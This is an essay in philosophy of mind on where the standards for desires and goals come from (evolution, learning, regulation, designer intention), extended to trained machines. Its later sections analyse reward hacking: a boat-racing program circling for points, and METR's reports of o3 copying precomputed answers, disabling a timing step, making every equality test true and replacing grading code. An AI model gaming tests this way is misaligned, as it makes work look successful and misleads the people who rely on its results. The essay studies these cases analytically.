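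In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett argues that preferences could have come before beliefs. Part of his evidence is that some reinforcement learning programs learn to rank actions without building any model of the world. He is cautious about the comparison because these programs often start with advantages an animal lacks. A chess program, for example, receives the position of every piece and doesn't have to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight. But if his explanation is right, preferences are useful because they help solve the problem of choosing efficiently. Evolution explains why animals have a solution to this problem, but a program can face it too.

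### Why stop at the reward system?

Defenders of the evolved-source claim trace the player's standard back to her reward system. But the reward system has causes too, such as the scarcity of sugar in ancestral environments. If standards pass from cause to effect, we need to know why the chain should end at the reward system, or at natural selection.

If everything with a standard had to get it from something that already had one, nothing would explain how the player's desire came to have a standard. The desire gets its standard from the reward system, which gets it from natural selection. But natural selection can't succeed or fail at anything, so it has no standard to pass on. Adding earlier sources wouldn't help, because the chain would either go on forever or end in something without a standard.

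The best reply is to reject the first assumption. On the selected-effects theory, functions begin with selection, which can create them without having a purpose of its own. Dennett has sometimes written as if Mother Nature had purposes, but taking this literally would bring the problem back, because it would explain the standards of minds by something that already has aims.

This reply stops the regress, but it also supports the case that learning can create functions of its own. Defenders of the evolved-source claim can answer that learning depends on an evolved brain, whereas evolution doesn't depend on learning. That is true, but an earlier cause doesn't set the standard for what comes later just because it came first. Evolution itself depends on sunlight and chemistry, and nobody thinks that these set the standard for how hearts should work.

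Biologists call an explanation ultimate when it appeals to past selection, and proximate when it appeals to the mechanism at work now. In this sense, the benefits of sugar are the ultimate explanation of a sweet tooth. They explain why people find sugar rewarding, but calling them "ultimate" doesn't mean they are the final test of everything people learn to want.

Tracing the standard all the way back to selection would also change what counts as success. Suppose the simulated animal takes a drink and its life ends before its next meal. The drink was a success by the animal's reward function, but it added nothing to the animal's fitness. If fitness set the standard for each act, the drink would have been a failure, and so would every chess win that did nothing for the player's reproduction. To avoid this result, defenders of the evolved-source claim need selection to explain why the reward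 system has a standard, and something closer to the player to determine what that standard requires of her. Millikan's relational functions have this form, since the general rule comes from selection and the particular goal comes from the person's circumstances.

It isn't clear that evolution supplies a single standard. Spurrett leaves open whether an organism's overall goal is reproductive success, some mixture of survival and reproduction, or the combined effect of genes whose interests conflict. His account works on any of these assumptions. But anyone who claims that evolution is the ultimate standard for human desires would have to choose among them, at least where they lead to different judgments.

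### Whether fitness is the right kind of success

Even if selection creates functions, these may be the wrong kind of standard for truth and satisfaction. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that biological functions concern practical success, which is different from accuracy. An example Spurrett takes from the philosopher Kim Sterelny illustrates the difference. Hairs on a cockroach's head respond to gusts of air and make it run, which is useful because enough of those gusts come from predators. Suppose a cockroach runs from a draught under a door. If its signal means that a predator is coming, the signal is false. But running from every gust kept its ancestors alive, so the mechanism is working well biologically.

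Defenders can answer as Papineau did about the vervets' eagle calls, that the signal is false because there is no predator, even though the mechanism is working. Burge's objection is harder to answer if the theory equates accuracy with usefulness, because an alarm can be false without doing any harm, or accurate but too late to help.

With desires, one kind of success more often occurs without the other. Someone who wants sex but not babies can use contraception and get exactly what she wants, although babies may have been crucial to the desire's evolution. Papineau can say that a desire's specific job is to produce an effect that comes before reproduction. But the desire to smoke, which people also fulfil, remains difficult to explain because selection didn't favour people for fulfilling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests he could say that such desires get their content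 from the concepts that make them up, provided that those concepts got theirs from other desires and beliefs.

Fodor later objected that thoughts can draw finer distinctions than any history of selection can. We can think of a figure as having three sides or as having three angles, but an animal that evolved to respond to three-sided figures also evolved to respond to three-angled ones, because they are the same figures. One reply is that we are thinking about a single property in two ways, using different concepts.

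Chess provides a similar case. Suppose a player gets a sweet each time she beats her aunt. She may want to win and regret that her aunt loses, or she may mainly want to see her aunt beaten. Natural selection couldn't have favoured one of these desires over the other through chess, and the sweets wouldn't separate them either, since every win is also a defeat for her aunt. If she wants to win but doesn't want anyone to lose, the difference has to come from how she thinks about the game or from what else she cares about.

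## Standards set by present regulation instead of past selection

Natural selection and learning both set standards through past events. Some philosophers look instead at what a system is doing now. One is Schroeder, a leading proponent of the view that desires are states of the reward system. In *New norms for teleosemantics* (2004), he argues that philosophers who explain content by functions should base those functions on cybernetic governance, in which one part of a system monitors and corrects another, instead of on natural selection. So he thinks the standards for mental states don't come from evolution.

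### Maps and saltshakers

In *Monsters Among Us*, Schroeder describes two ways people make one thing represent another. In the first, a mapmaker draws lines to match the streets, and from then on the map is supposed to match them, even while it lies in a drawer. In the second, someone describing a bicycle crash might move a saltshaker across the table the way the cyclist moved. Nobody designed the saltshaker to represent a cyclist, and it represents one only while the speaker is moving it for that purpose.

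Schroeder thinks natural selection and trial-and-error learning resemble the mapmaker, because what a thing is supposed to do then depends on its history. He wants a natural process that resembles the hand on the saltshaker, and he proposes regulation. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, lists the conditions for a regulating system that Schroeder bases on work by the philosopher Fred Adams:

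- It can carry information that it has reached its goal state.
- Information about its present state and its output feeds back into it.
- This feedback leads it to reduce the difference between its present state and the goal.

Body temperature is one example. A person sweats when she is too hot and shivers when she is too cold. Her temperature is supposed to stay near 37 degrees because this mechanism is keeping it there. Schroeder considers it irrelevant whether the mechanism evolved to do this.

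He applies the same idea to representations. Suppose the player mistakes a bishop for a pawn, then looks again and notices the error. The state in her visual system is supposed to match the piece because her brain tends to change that state when they don't match. If regulation can also explain how she thinks about winning, Schroeder's theory of desire can add that a connection to her reward system makes this thought a desire. Neither step requires facts about her ancestors. But the account works best for perception, and it is harder to say what corrects a thought about a game she hasn't played yet.

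Schroeder's case against evolutionary theories relies partly on experiments in which surgeons redirected the optic nerves of infant ferrets and hamsters to parts of the brain that normally relay sound or touch. The cortex that received these signals developed a fairly regular map of the visual field, and the animals behaved as if they could see, though poorly. Natural selection favoured auditory cortex for its response to sound. Schroeder argues that evolutionary theories must therefore say that the rewired ferret's auditory cortex still represents sounds, and that the ferret doesn't really see.

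Millikan could answer that the cortex has the relational function of organising itself to suit whatever signals it receives, much as the chameleon's skin has the function of matching its background. Schroeder replies that such drastic reorganisation did not benefit the animals' ancestors, so natural selection never favoured it. This reply is less decisive than he suggests, because if derived functions are as compatible with unusual causes as Roloff thinks, a rewired cortex might have one too.

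Schroeder also imagines a baby born, by luck, with her auditory cortex already organised like an adult's. She would grow up acting exactly like people who can hear. But if functions came only from learning, nothing in her brain would represent sound, because learning never had to select anything there. A theory based on present control avoids this result.

### Regulation as a form of selection

González de Prado and Saborido (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection* while keeping the selected-effects theory. They argue that selection happens whenever a process reinforces some things and inhibits others because of their effects, and that regulation does this.

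Their main example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which can only swim straight ahead or tumble, which points it in a random new direction. The proteins that control its movement let it keep swimming when the concentration of a nutrient is rising and make it tumble when the concentration is falling. Movements towards the nutrient therefore last longer than movements away from it, and González de Prado and Saborido conclude that the purpose of the movement is to reach higher concentrations. This selection among movements happens while the bacterium swims, so the purpose doesn't depend on its ancestors.

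They then imagine bacteria whose receptors respond in the same way to a new substance that does them no good. Swimming towards it would have a purpose that conflicts with what evolution favoured. This is like the rats that pressed a lever for electrical stimulation, except that the bacteria need not have learned anything.

González de Prado and Saborido drop Garson's requirement of a population, which was hard to apply to the chess program. An examiner can select candidates for an award even if only one person applies, because that person must pass to get it. They do require a specialised part that regulates. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, but no part of it monitors or corrects its position, so it has no purpose.

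As they acknowledge, their theory gives the regulator no standard of its own unless something else regulates it. This matters for addiction. When a man addicted to cocaine deletes his dealer's number, his plans are correcting behaviour that his reward system reinforced, so the behaviour fails by the standard of his plans. But his reward system may also be weakening his resolve, and then his plans fail by its standard. We can't tell from regulation which of the two has gone wrong, but we might be able to if the reward system had an evolved standard.

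### Organisms that keep themselves going

A standard can also come from what keeps an organism alive now. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) starts from the fact that an organism's parts maintain one another. The heart pumps blood, which helps keep the body alive, and the body maintains the heart. Pumping therefore helps explain why a particular heart still exists, without reference to ancestral hearts. Pumping also sets a standard for the heart, because the organisation that maintains the heart depends on it.

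Mossio and colleagues think that earlier theories based on feedback and goals were too permissive. Such theories do not easily distinguish organisms from physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium, and they can count harmful behaviour as functional. Their defenders have tried to repair them. For example, *Teleological Functions* (2021) presents a revised account in which functions are contributions to goals.

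Self-maintenance gives a clear standard for what a heart should do, but not for the desire to win at chess. The player would survive if she never won again, and her midnight games may even be bad for her. A defender of this standard could say that winning maintains her interest in chess, which leads her to play and win again. But the man's grip on the electric pole also maintained itself, and it had no function. To treat the two cases differently, the defender would have to show that her interest belongs to an organisation whose parts maintain one another, and that winning contributes to it.

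### A duplicate with no past

The Swampman case separates these views. The original Swampman is a duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson, but suppose that lightning strikes a swamp and chance produces an exact duplicate of the player. She walks to the nearest chess club, sits down and says she wants to win. The theories disagree about whether she does:

| Source of the standard | Does winning count as success for the duplicate? |
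|---|---|
| Natural selection only | No, however long she lives |
| Learning from feedback, as in Shea's theory | Not at first, but it can once she has learned enough |
| Present control, as in Schroeder's theory | Yes, if her brain already regulates the relevant states |
| Regulation as selection, as in González de Prado and Saborido's theory | Yes, once a regulator in her brain has reinforced behaviour because it leads to wins |
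| Self-maintenance | Her heart soon has a standard, but her chess may not |

Many philosophers find the first answer absurd. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that this apparent absurdity was the most important reason philosophers in an informal survey gave for not adopting a historical theory of content.

Defenders of historical theories have a principled reason to accept it. In *What really lives in the swamp?*, Richmond (2025) explains Millikan's argument that scientific categories should group things that are alike for a reason. Human beings are alike because they share a history, whereas the duplicate is like them by accident. Millikan concludes that the duplicate is not a member of the human species and, for the same reason, does not belong with creatures that have mental representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we can recognise thoughts and desires without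 being experts on their nature, just as we can recognise water without being experts on water. However, water is water whatever its history, so the comparison can also be used against historical theories.

Richmond agrees that Swampman isn't a straightforward counterexample, but uses him in a different argument. Suppose we send Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both teams study how their subject remembers things and finds his way around. Richmond argues that their explanations would be equally successful and would use the same methods. If Swampman's lack of history makes no difference to the explanations, they don't depend on history. Scientists reason the same way when they find that a frog snaps at a piece of cardboard moving like a fly, and conclude that the frog doesn't rely on the fly's other features.

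Some defenders reply that even Swampman soon acquires a history of learning, which might support the explanations. Richmond answers that scientists could study him before he acquires one. His argument is good evidence that scientists can explain how a mind works without knowing its history. It is weaker evidence that the duplicate can fail at anything, because Richmond allows that scientists could describe her behaviour simply as a pattern, and a pattern need not be a success or a failure. A theory of regulation would still have to explain why losing is a failure for her.

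### The problem of unfavourable conditions

Hundertmark argues that theories like Schroeder's face a dilemma. These theories explain content by what a system would do, such as correct a representation that doesn't match the world. But what a system would do depends on its circumstances. A blindfolded person can still picture or hallucinate a cup, but her visual system can't check the image against anything. If her actual circumstances count, the image isn't about anything while she wears the blindfold. Similarly, if the player's desire depended on her being able to correct her play, she might stop wanting to win whenever her internet connection failed.

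The obvious reply is that unusual conditions shouldn't count. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, even though the film stops it from dissolving in water. A blindfold might likewise mask the visual system's tendency to correct itself without removing it. But then we need to know which conditions are normal. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is that conditions are normal when everything around the system works as designed, and that in biology "designed" refers to past selection. The standards would then depend on past selection again, and the problem of Swampman would return.

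Defenders could try to describe normal conditions without mentioning design, perhaps as the conditions in which a regulator regulates. Hundertmark himself notes that aluminium counts as a superconductor because of how it behaves near −272 °C, even though those conditions are unusual and nobody designed aluminium for them.

The rewired ferrets show why this is too broad. An ordinary ferret's auditory cortex would also process visual signals if someone had connected it to the eyes early enough. If that possibility counted, the cortex would have the function of representing light even in a ferret that only hears with it. Defenders therefore have to exclude the surgery but not the removal of a blindfold. They might say that a blindfold leaves the brain's wiring unchanged, whereas the surgery creates a different regulator. This handles the blindfold case, but not the case of a person who has lost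 her eyes and still has visual images.

Hundertmark thinks a more promising solution is to base functions on what systems of a type do, instead of on what one system would do. A damaged eye could then have a standard because eyes in general provide visual information. But this requires a way to sort things into types, and if we sort them by common ancestry, the duplicate's eyes don't belong to the type. The dilemma is a serious problem for theories that try to avoid any appeal to history, but less so for the view that regulation is one source of standards among several.

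### Machines that correct themselves

While the chess program is training, the feedback from its scores comes close to meeting Schroeder's conditions for regulation. If it meets them, the program's play is supposed to lead to wins because the feedback is currently pushing it toward winning, even though the program did not evolve.

Once engineers turn off the learning, nothing adjusts the program after a loss. The saltshaker comparison implies that the standard should disappear as soon as the control stops. But if the program would correct itself again once someone turned the learning back on, the switch may only mask its tendency to do so, as the cling film masks the sugar's solubility. Schroeder's theory doesn't clearly settle whether the standard remains unless it specifies which conditions are normal.

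A program can regulate what it does even after it has stopped learning. Some chess programs examine the likely replies to a move before they play it, and reject moves that turn out badly. A coding program can test its own work and revise the code until the tests pass, without changing any connections in its network. On a theory of present control, having a standard depends mainly on detecting and correcting errors while working, and learning is only one way to do that. A model that produces an answer in one step, without checking it, has a weaker claim to a standard of this kind.

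González de Prado and Saborido limit their theory to organisms, in which the regulator is part of the living system and depends on the rest of it. A training procedure usually runs outside the network it adjusts and doesn't depend on the network to keep running. Defenders of step 5 can therefore call the program's standard borrowed without mentioning evolution, because its regulator belongs to its engineers, while the player's is part of her. But this distinction depends on how the machine is built. Engineers could put the learning procedure inside a robot that also manages its own power supply and repairs. Mossio and colleagues expected their approach to extend to artefacts, though they left the details for later work.

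### Whether the parts have to care

The abstract *Desire homuncularism* sets a stricter requirement for machines. It is very probably by the philosopher Steve Petersen, who describes the same project in a Manifund funding proposal, *Teleology, agential risks, and AI well-being*. He mentions a draft and a talk at Hong Kong University, but no published paper.

According to the abstract, Dennett had long been sympathetic to comparisons between minds and simple machines, but he changed his mind. In a 2017 work, influenced by Deacon, he suggested that a genuine mind needs parts that have simpler forms of caring and agency. *The beginnings of purpose* (2020) reports that he and the biologist Michael Levin made a related claim in 2020, when they argued that even a single cell is an agent with its own goals, though not a conscious one.

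Petersen illustrates the idea with a corporation and a volunteer club. A stereotypical corporation still aims at profit after it replaces an employee, but a club's goals shift when it gains or loses a member, because they come from what its members want. Petersen thinks genuine desires are more like the club's goals. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is more like the corporation, since none of its parts has anything at stake in winning. He suspects the same is true of today's language models.

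His other argument is that goals with many sources are harder to satisfy falsely. Someone could satisfy a corporation's profit motive by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, but to falsely satisfy a club, he would have to deceive every member about the things that member cares about. Similarly, an engineer could give the chess program a score of 1 for games it had lost, and its training would treat them as wins. A false result on the player's screen might please her for a moment, but it wouldn't give her the company or the well-played game she also wanted.

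This plausibly explains why her desire seems richer than the program's goal, but a goal that is easy to fake can still have a standard. A corporation that loses money has failed to make a profit, even if none of its employees cares. The spreadsheet example depends on such a standard, because the numbers can be false only if they differ from the real profit.

The requirement that caring parts have caring parts themselves also has to end somewhere. In Deacon's theory, it ends with physical processes that would normally run down but keep one another going. These processes have no caring parts, so at the lowest level caring has to come from how the parts are organised. Petersen accepts that a machine could have the same organisation. On his view, today's programs fall short because of how they are built, and an evolutionary history wouldn't by itself correct that.

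## What a designer's intention contributes to a machine's goals

Defenders of step 5 say that any standard a machine's goal has is borrowed from its designer. The chess program's engineers meant it to win, their table of scores rewards wins, and the trained program plays to win, so it hardly matters whether the standard comes from their intention or from the reward they wrote. But a designer can intend one thing and write a reward for another, and training can then produce a program that pursues a third. To say whether such a program has failed, we have to decide which of the three is its goal.

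### The boat race

In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) explains that most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points only for hitting targets laid out along the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well a boat raced.

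The program learned to steer its boat into a lagoon and turn in a large circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Did the boat fail? Suppose that the researchers turn off the program's learning and then make the targets in the lagoon worthless. The program would presumably keep circling, since nothing would now change it. The answers depend on what fixes its goal:

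| What fixes the goal | The boat circles and scores highly | The boat finishes with fewer points | The boat keeps hitting worthless targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers meant: finishing the race | Failure | Success | Failure |
| What the written reward pays for: points | Success | Failure | Failure |
| What the trained program pursues: perhaps hitting targets | Success | Failure | Success |

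The last row needs the word "perhaps" because training favoured the circling both for hitting targets and for raising the score, much as selection favoured the antelope's gene for several effects at once. Butlin's account supports the score as the goal, since he takes a learner's goal to be more reward. The last row also needs a theory of error, because if "what the program pursues" meant only "what the program does", the program could never fail at it. Theories on which learning creates functions provide one, since a boat that steers at a target and misses has failed to do what training reinforced.

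DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping is safe if each bonus equals the change in some fixed measure of progress, as in Dayan's formula for sweetness, where the boost from a sweet taste is later subtracted. Suppose each target marked one unit of progress and rewards were not discounted. A boat that hit three targets and circled back to its starting point would gain 3 points and lose 3. In the actual game, the boat gained points on every lap and lost none, so circling scored higher than racing.

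Better shaping would have fixed this race, but such gaps are hard to rule out in general. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if increasing one can never decrease the other. Suppose the researchers value a sunken boat at 0, last place at 1 and a win at 10, while the written reward gives these outcomes 0, 9 and 10. Both scales rank the outcomes in the same order. But a program that wins half its races and sinks in the other half averages 5 on both scales. If it switches to finishing last every time, its written reward rises to 9 while its value to the researchers falls to 1.

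*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that when a program may act partly at random, there is always some change in behaviour that would score higher on the reward function its designer wrote and lower on the one she intended, unless the two functions rank all behaviour identically or one of them is constant. Training may never find that change, and there may be no such change if the program has only a limited set of behaviours to choose from. Still, a designer who specifies only roughly what she wants has usually specified a different goal.

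### How makers give things functions

The researchers' intention seems to give the boat some kind of standard. If an inventor makes a new kind of corkscrew and it snaps on the first cork, it has failed, even though no corkscrew like it ever pulled a cork. Millikan can explain this with derived functions. The inventor's intention has the function of bringing about what she intends, and it does so by means of the corkscrew, so the corkscrew takes on the function of pulling corks. If factories keep copying the design because it works, later corkscrews also have a direct function, as hearts do.

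By the same reasoning, the boat program has the derived function of racing well, because the researchers produced it for that purpose. Its training may also give it the function of getting points. When it circles, it performs the second function but not the first. Cocaine-seeking may involve the same conflict between an inherited standard and a learned one, so such a conflict doesn't set machines apart from people.

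Millikan's theory also makes it hard to say that machines have no evolved standard. On her view, the researchers' intentions get their function from evolved mechanisms for forming and carrying out intentions. The boat's function therefore also comes from evolution, but indirectly, through the researchers. A defender of step 5 who accepts this has to argue that this indirectness makes the standard the researchers' and not the boat's.

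### Searle and Dennett on borrowed meaning

The philosopher John Searle distinguishes two kinds of intentionality, the philosophical term for being about something. The words on a shopping list have derived intentionality, because they are about milk only through people's use of them. The shopper's thought of milk has original, or intrinsic, intentionality, because it needs no reader to give it a meaning. Searle argues that computers, like the list, have only derived intentionality. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, calls this one of the most influential arguments against the view that computers can think.

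Searle's argument supports the evolved-source claim less than it first seems to, because he attributes original intentionality to what brains can cause, whatever their evolutionary history. Anyone who thinks original intentionality depends on evolution has to give a separate reason.

Dennett replies to Searle in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", a chapter of his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. He accepts that the intentionality of machines is derived but argues that ours is too. One of his examples is an American drinks machine with a device that accepts quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the device into a state that we can read as "this is a quarter". A metal slug of the right size and weight can put it into the same state, and we call that a mistake.

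Now someone ships the machine to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, has the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as the American quarter. The machine goes into the same state for the same objects as before, but its new owners want it to accept quarter-balboas, so American quarters now count as slugs. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what counts as a mistake must depend on its makers, owners and users.

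The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks a drinks machine is a poor model of anything with goals. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he points out that nothing such a machine does is an attempt to get coins. He says that a system has real goals only if they unite behaviour that no single mechanical rule could unite. A thermostat fails this test, even though we could say that it tries to keep a room near 68 degrees, because a simple rule covers everything it does. Its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. A hungry animal passes because it runs, digs, climbs or keeps still in response to many different sights and smells, and the common feature of these responses is that they tend to get it food.

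Bennett treats this as a matter of degree, and the boat falls in between. If its circling is a fixed routine, a simple rule may describe it. If the program could also reach the targets from new positions and around other boats, it would be more like the animal. This test doesn't depend on who built the system or why, so a machine could pass it whatever its designer intended.

The robot in Dennett's other example does have goals. Suppose you have yourself frozen in a capsule so that you can see the twenty-fifth century, and you build a robot to carry the capsule and keep it safe. You can't foresee what the robot will meet, so you make it able to learn, plan, find energy and deal with rival robots. After a century it may be pursuing projects you never thought of, some of them bad for you. Searle would have to say that all its goals are borrowed from you. But Dennett, following the biologist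 Richard Dawkins, thinks we are survival machines for our genes, much as the robot is for you, so by Searle's reasoning our goals would be borrowed from natural selection.

Many philosophers dismissed the comparison. Dennett (1994) wrote in *Postscript, 1994* that their dismissal surprised him because the biology behind the comparison is uncontroversial. Nanay disagrees about how much the biology shows. Dennett's argument requires natural selection to explain our minds the way a programmer's design explains a computer, and philosophers of biology dispute whether it can.

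Nanay discusses an argument from Elliott Sober. An animal has two offspring, one of which has a useful new trait because of a mutation. The other dies young, and the survivor has a daughter who inherits the trait. The daughter has it because of mutation and inheritance, and the selection that removed her uncle made no difference to that. Karen Neander replies that selection can help to create traits over many generations, because it affects which earlier changes later mutations can build on.

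Dennett's comparison survives this objection if Neander is right, but if Sober is right, the programmer's side of the comparison looks odd for a trained machine. OpenAI's researchers set up a process that produced variations and reinforced some of them; they did not write the circling into the program. Nanay notes that the usual way to resist Searle is to deny that computers' intentionality is derived. He already thought this increasingly promising in 2006, because some AI systems were acquiring abilities that nobody had built in.

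### What evolution might supply that intention lacks

The drinks machine's standard changes with its owners' wishes and a heart's doesn't, which may be one difference between machines and organs. But a trained program's standard doesn't depend on its owner's wishes either. Suppose a father buys the chess program and wants it to lose to his son, but it keeps beating the boy. It fails to do what the father wants, but training still shaped its moves for winning, and his wishes can't change that.

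Unlike a designer, evolution can also start a chain of standards without relying on a mind that already has a standard. But only the first standard in the chain has to arise this way, so a standard that comes from a designer isn't necessarily defective.

Selection often favours traits that harm the creatures that have them. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, and the effort of reaching the spawning grounds helps to kill them. If a function had to benefit its owner, the salmon's drive to swim upstream would have no function. So a defender can't distinguish evolved functions from an artefact's by saying that evolved functions benefit the creature that has them, whereas an artefact's function benefits someone else.

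The biggest difference is that a function from selection requires a record of success, such as ancestral hearts pumping blood. A designer's intention can set a standard without any such record. If an inventor builds a machine to run forever without fuel, that is what the machine is for, even though no machine could do it.

The boat program built up the missing record of success during training, when it hit thousands of targets, and that helps explain why it now steers as it does. But this is a record of scoring points, and the researchers meant the program to race. So if a defender of step 5 relies on evolution's record of success, the boat's training also gives it a standard of that sort, though not the one the researchers intended.

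The player's childhood shows why a trainer's intention and a learner's goal can differ. Suppose her aunt meant to teach her patience. Her aunt gave her sweets for winning, and the girl came to want to win. If the girl had moved a piece while her aunt was making tea, she could have earned a sweet by the rule and still let her aunt down. We wouldn't say the girl really wanted patience just because her aunt meant to teach it.

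Creating someone for a purpose doesn't by itself make that purpose her goal. If a couple have a child so that someone will take over the farm, their intention gives her a place in their plans, but what she wants depends on what happens in her. If the same is true of machines, the researchers' intention gives the boat program a function, so we can call it a bad racer, but it doesn't make racing the program's goal. This would hold even though the researchers made the program, whereas the aunt only influenced a girl who already existed.

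### Treating the written reward as evidence

An engineer can try to build a machine that aims at what she meant rather than at the reward she wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a written reward is only evidence of the intended one, and that we should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on ground with no lava and writes a reward that doesn't account for lava. If the robot later encounters lava and takes her reward literally, it may drive straight in. But where Alice tested the robot, a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote, so we can't tell from her choice of reward whether she minds lava.

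Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as a probability:

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ])

Here w̃ is the written reward, w* is the intended reward and M is the environment Alice had in mind. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The term φ counts the features of a route, such as the number of steps on grass, and w* · φ is how much that route is worth to Alice. E is the average over the routes the robot would take in M if it followed the written reward. The formula makes Alice more likely to write rewards that lead to behaviour she likes, and β measures how good she is at this. The robot then reverses the reasoning with Bayes' rule:

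P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M) · P(w*)

The last term is how likely each intention was before Alice wrote anything. Suppose she can write only two rewards, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it over the lawn. She writes the dirt reward. Let β be 1, and let three intentions be equally likely at first. Under the first intention in the table, Alice writes the dirt reward with probability e² / (e² + e⁰), or about 0.88.

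| What Alice may have meant | Worth of the dirt path | Worth of the lawn | Chance of writing the dirt reward | Probability once she has written it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer dirt, lava is harmless | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Prefer dirt, avoid lava | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Prefer grass, lava is harmless | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The robot now has good evidence that Alice prefers dirt, but none about lava. Suppose a shortcut over lava is worth 3 if lava is harmless and −10 if it isn't, while a detour along dirt is worth 2 if she prefers dirt and 0 if she prefers grass. A literal robot takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot compares the worst outcome of each route, −10 against 0, and takes the detour.

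They tested the method in simulated landscapes where lava covered 5 percent of the ground, and their robot entered it less often than one that took its reward literally. The method also helped in a version of the boat problem where two sensors agreed during training but disagreed later, much as the boat in CoastRunners could score points without racing. It helped even when the robot had no category for lava and received only 50 raw numbers about each square, though it did worse when a classifier first assigned every square to a familiar category.

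Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot this cautious would also avoid a giant pot of gold if its designer had never mentioned gold. Their method also assumes that the robot considers something close to the true intention from the start, and that designers make no systematic errors. No human designers took part in the experiments.

Inverse reward design assumes that the intended reward is the one that matters, so it can't show that intention fixes a machine's goal. But it does change how the machine relates to the intention. Alice judges the literal robot by her intention, which plays no part in how that robot chooses a route. A robot using inverse reward design would change its route if it learned more about what she meant, so her intention is part of what it pursues. Someone running an errand for a friend is similarly trying to bring back what the friend wanted. If he brings back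 the wrong bread, he has failed at something he was trying to do, even though the errand began with the friend.

### Vague and conflicting intentions

Alice never thought about lava, so it is a little odd to say she meant the robot to avoid it. We say so because she would have said yes if we had asked her. But if we had asked whether the robot should take four extra seconds to go around a shallow puddle, she might have had no answer.

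The mathematics tends to obscure gaps in a designer's intention. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as the designer's preferences over outcomes, gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1, and assumes that these preferences are too complex to write down exactly. But a real designer may have no such number for many outcomes. If her intention fixes the goal, the robot can't be right or wrong in those cases, even though the written reward still gives a definite score.

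Evolved standards are no less vague than intended ones, so vagueness is no reason to prefer the evolved ones. Millikan accepts that it is often unclear what a trait was selected for. Dennett goes further and thinks that when several accounts of a trait's function fit the evidence equally well, there is no fact about which is correct, and so no fact about what the corresponding thought means.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to a designer who writes a separate reward for each environment. It looks for one intended reward that would make all the written ones likely. Suppose Alice rewards only speed on a course without grass, and penalises grass on a course with a large lawn. An intention to go fast and stay off any grass would explain both rewards, even though they seem to conflict.

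This works only if there is one intended reward to find. If Alice cares about speed and a colleague who owns the lawn cares about the grass, the robot might infer a compromise that neither of them intended. The boat race also involved two groups, since the makers of CoastRunners decided what earned points and researchers at OpenAI decided to use those points for training. The game's makers presumably added the targets to make racing more fun, not to measure how well a program can learn.

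### Programs that know what their designers meant

The boat program had no concept of a race. More recent systems can often state what their users want, yet still do something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes examples from METR's tests. In one, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program, whose output a scoring program would compare with the right answer. o3's code found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a step needed to measure the running time correctly. In another task, o3 changed the equality test so that every comparison came out true, and in a third it replaced the grading code with code that always reported success.

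METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan to copy the answer followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the problem in the intended way, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

A machine can have accurate information about its designer's intention, and even state it, without being guided by it. This counts against the idea that a machine automatically pursues what its designer meant. People can also know an intention and not follow it, but METR knows of only one human tester who cheated in the way the models did, even though testers could earn money for high scores.

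It is less clear what o3 was pursuing. METR points out that the model receives no reward for its scores in these tests, so the cheating is probably a habit carried over from training. In some tasks o3 tried to read answers that weren't there. Those attempts failed whether the goal was to solve the problem, earn points or find the answers.

The tricks do well on Bennett's test, because copying an answer, redefining equality and replacing a grader have little in common as code except that each could produce a high score without the work. But METR found cheating in only 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. In another set, where models could see all of the scoring code, o3 eventually cheated in every run of one task. On some tasks, o3 consistently described its tricks as what the user wanted. METR also suggests that a model may treat a test as a game in which finding loopholes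 is part of the challenge. These results fit a tendency that depends heavily on the situation better than they fit a fixed desire for high scores.

### Intentions in writing

AI companies now publish their intentions for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how the company's models should behave. OpenAI revised it in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company did so because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Anthropic guides its models with written principles that it calls a constitution.

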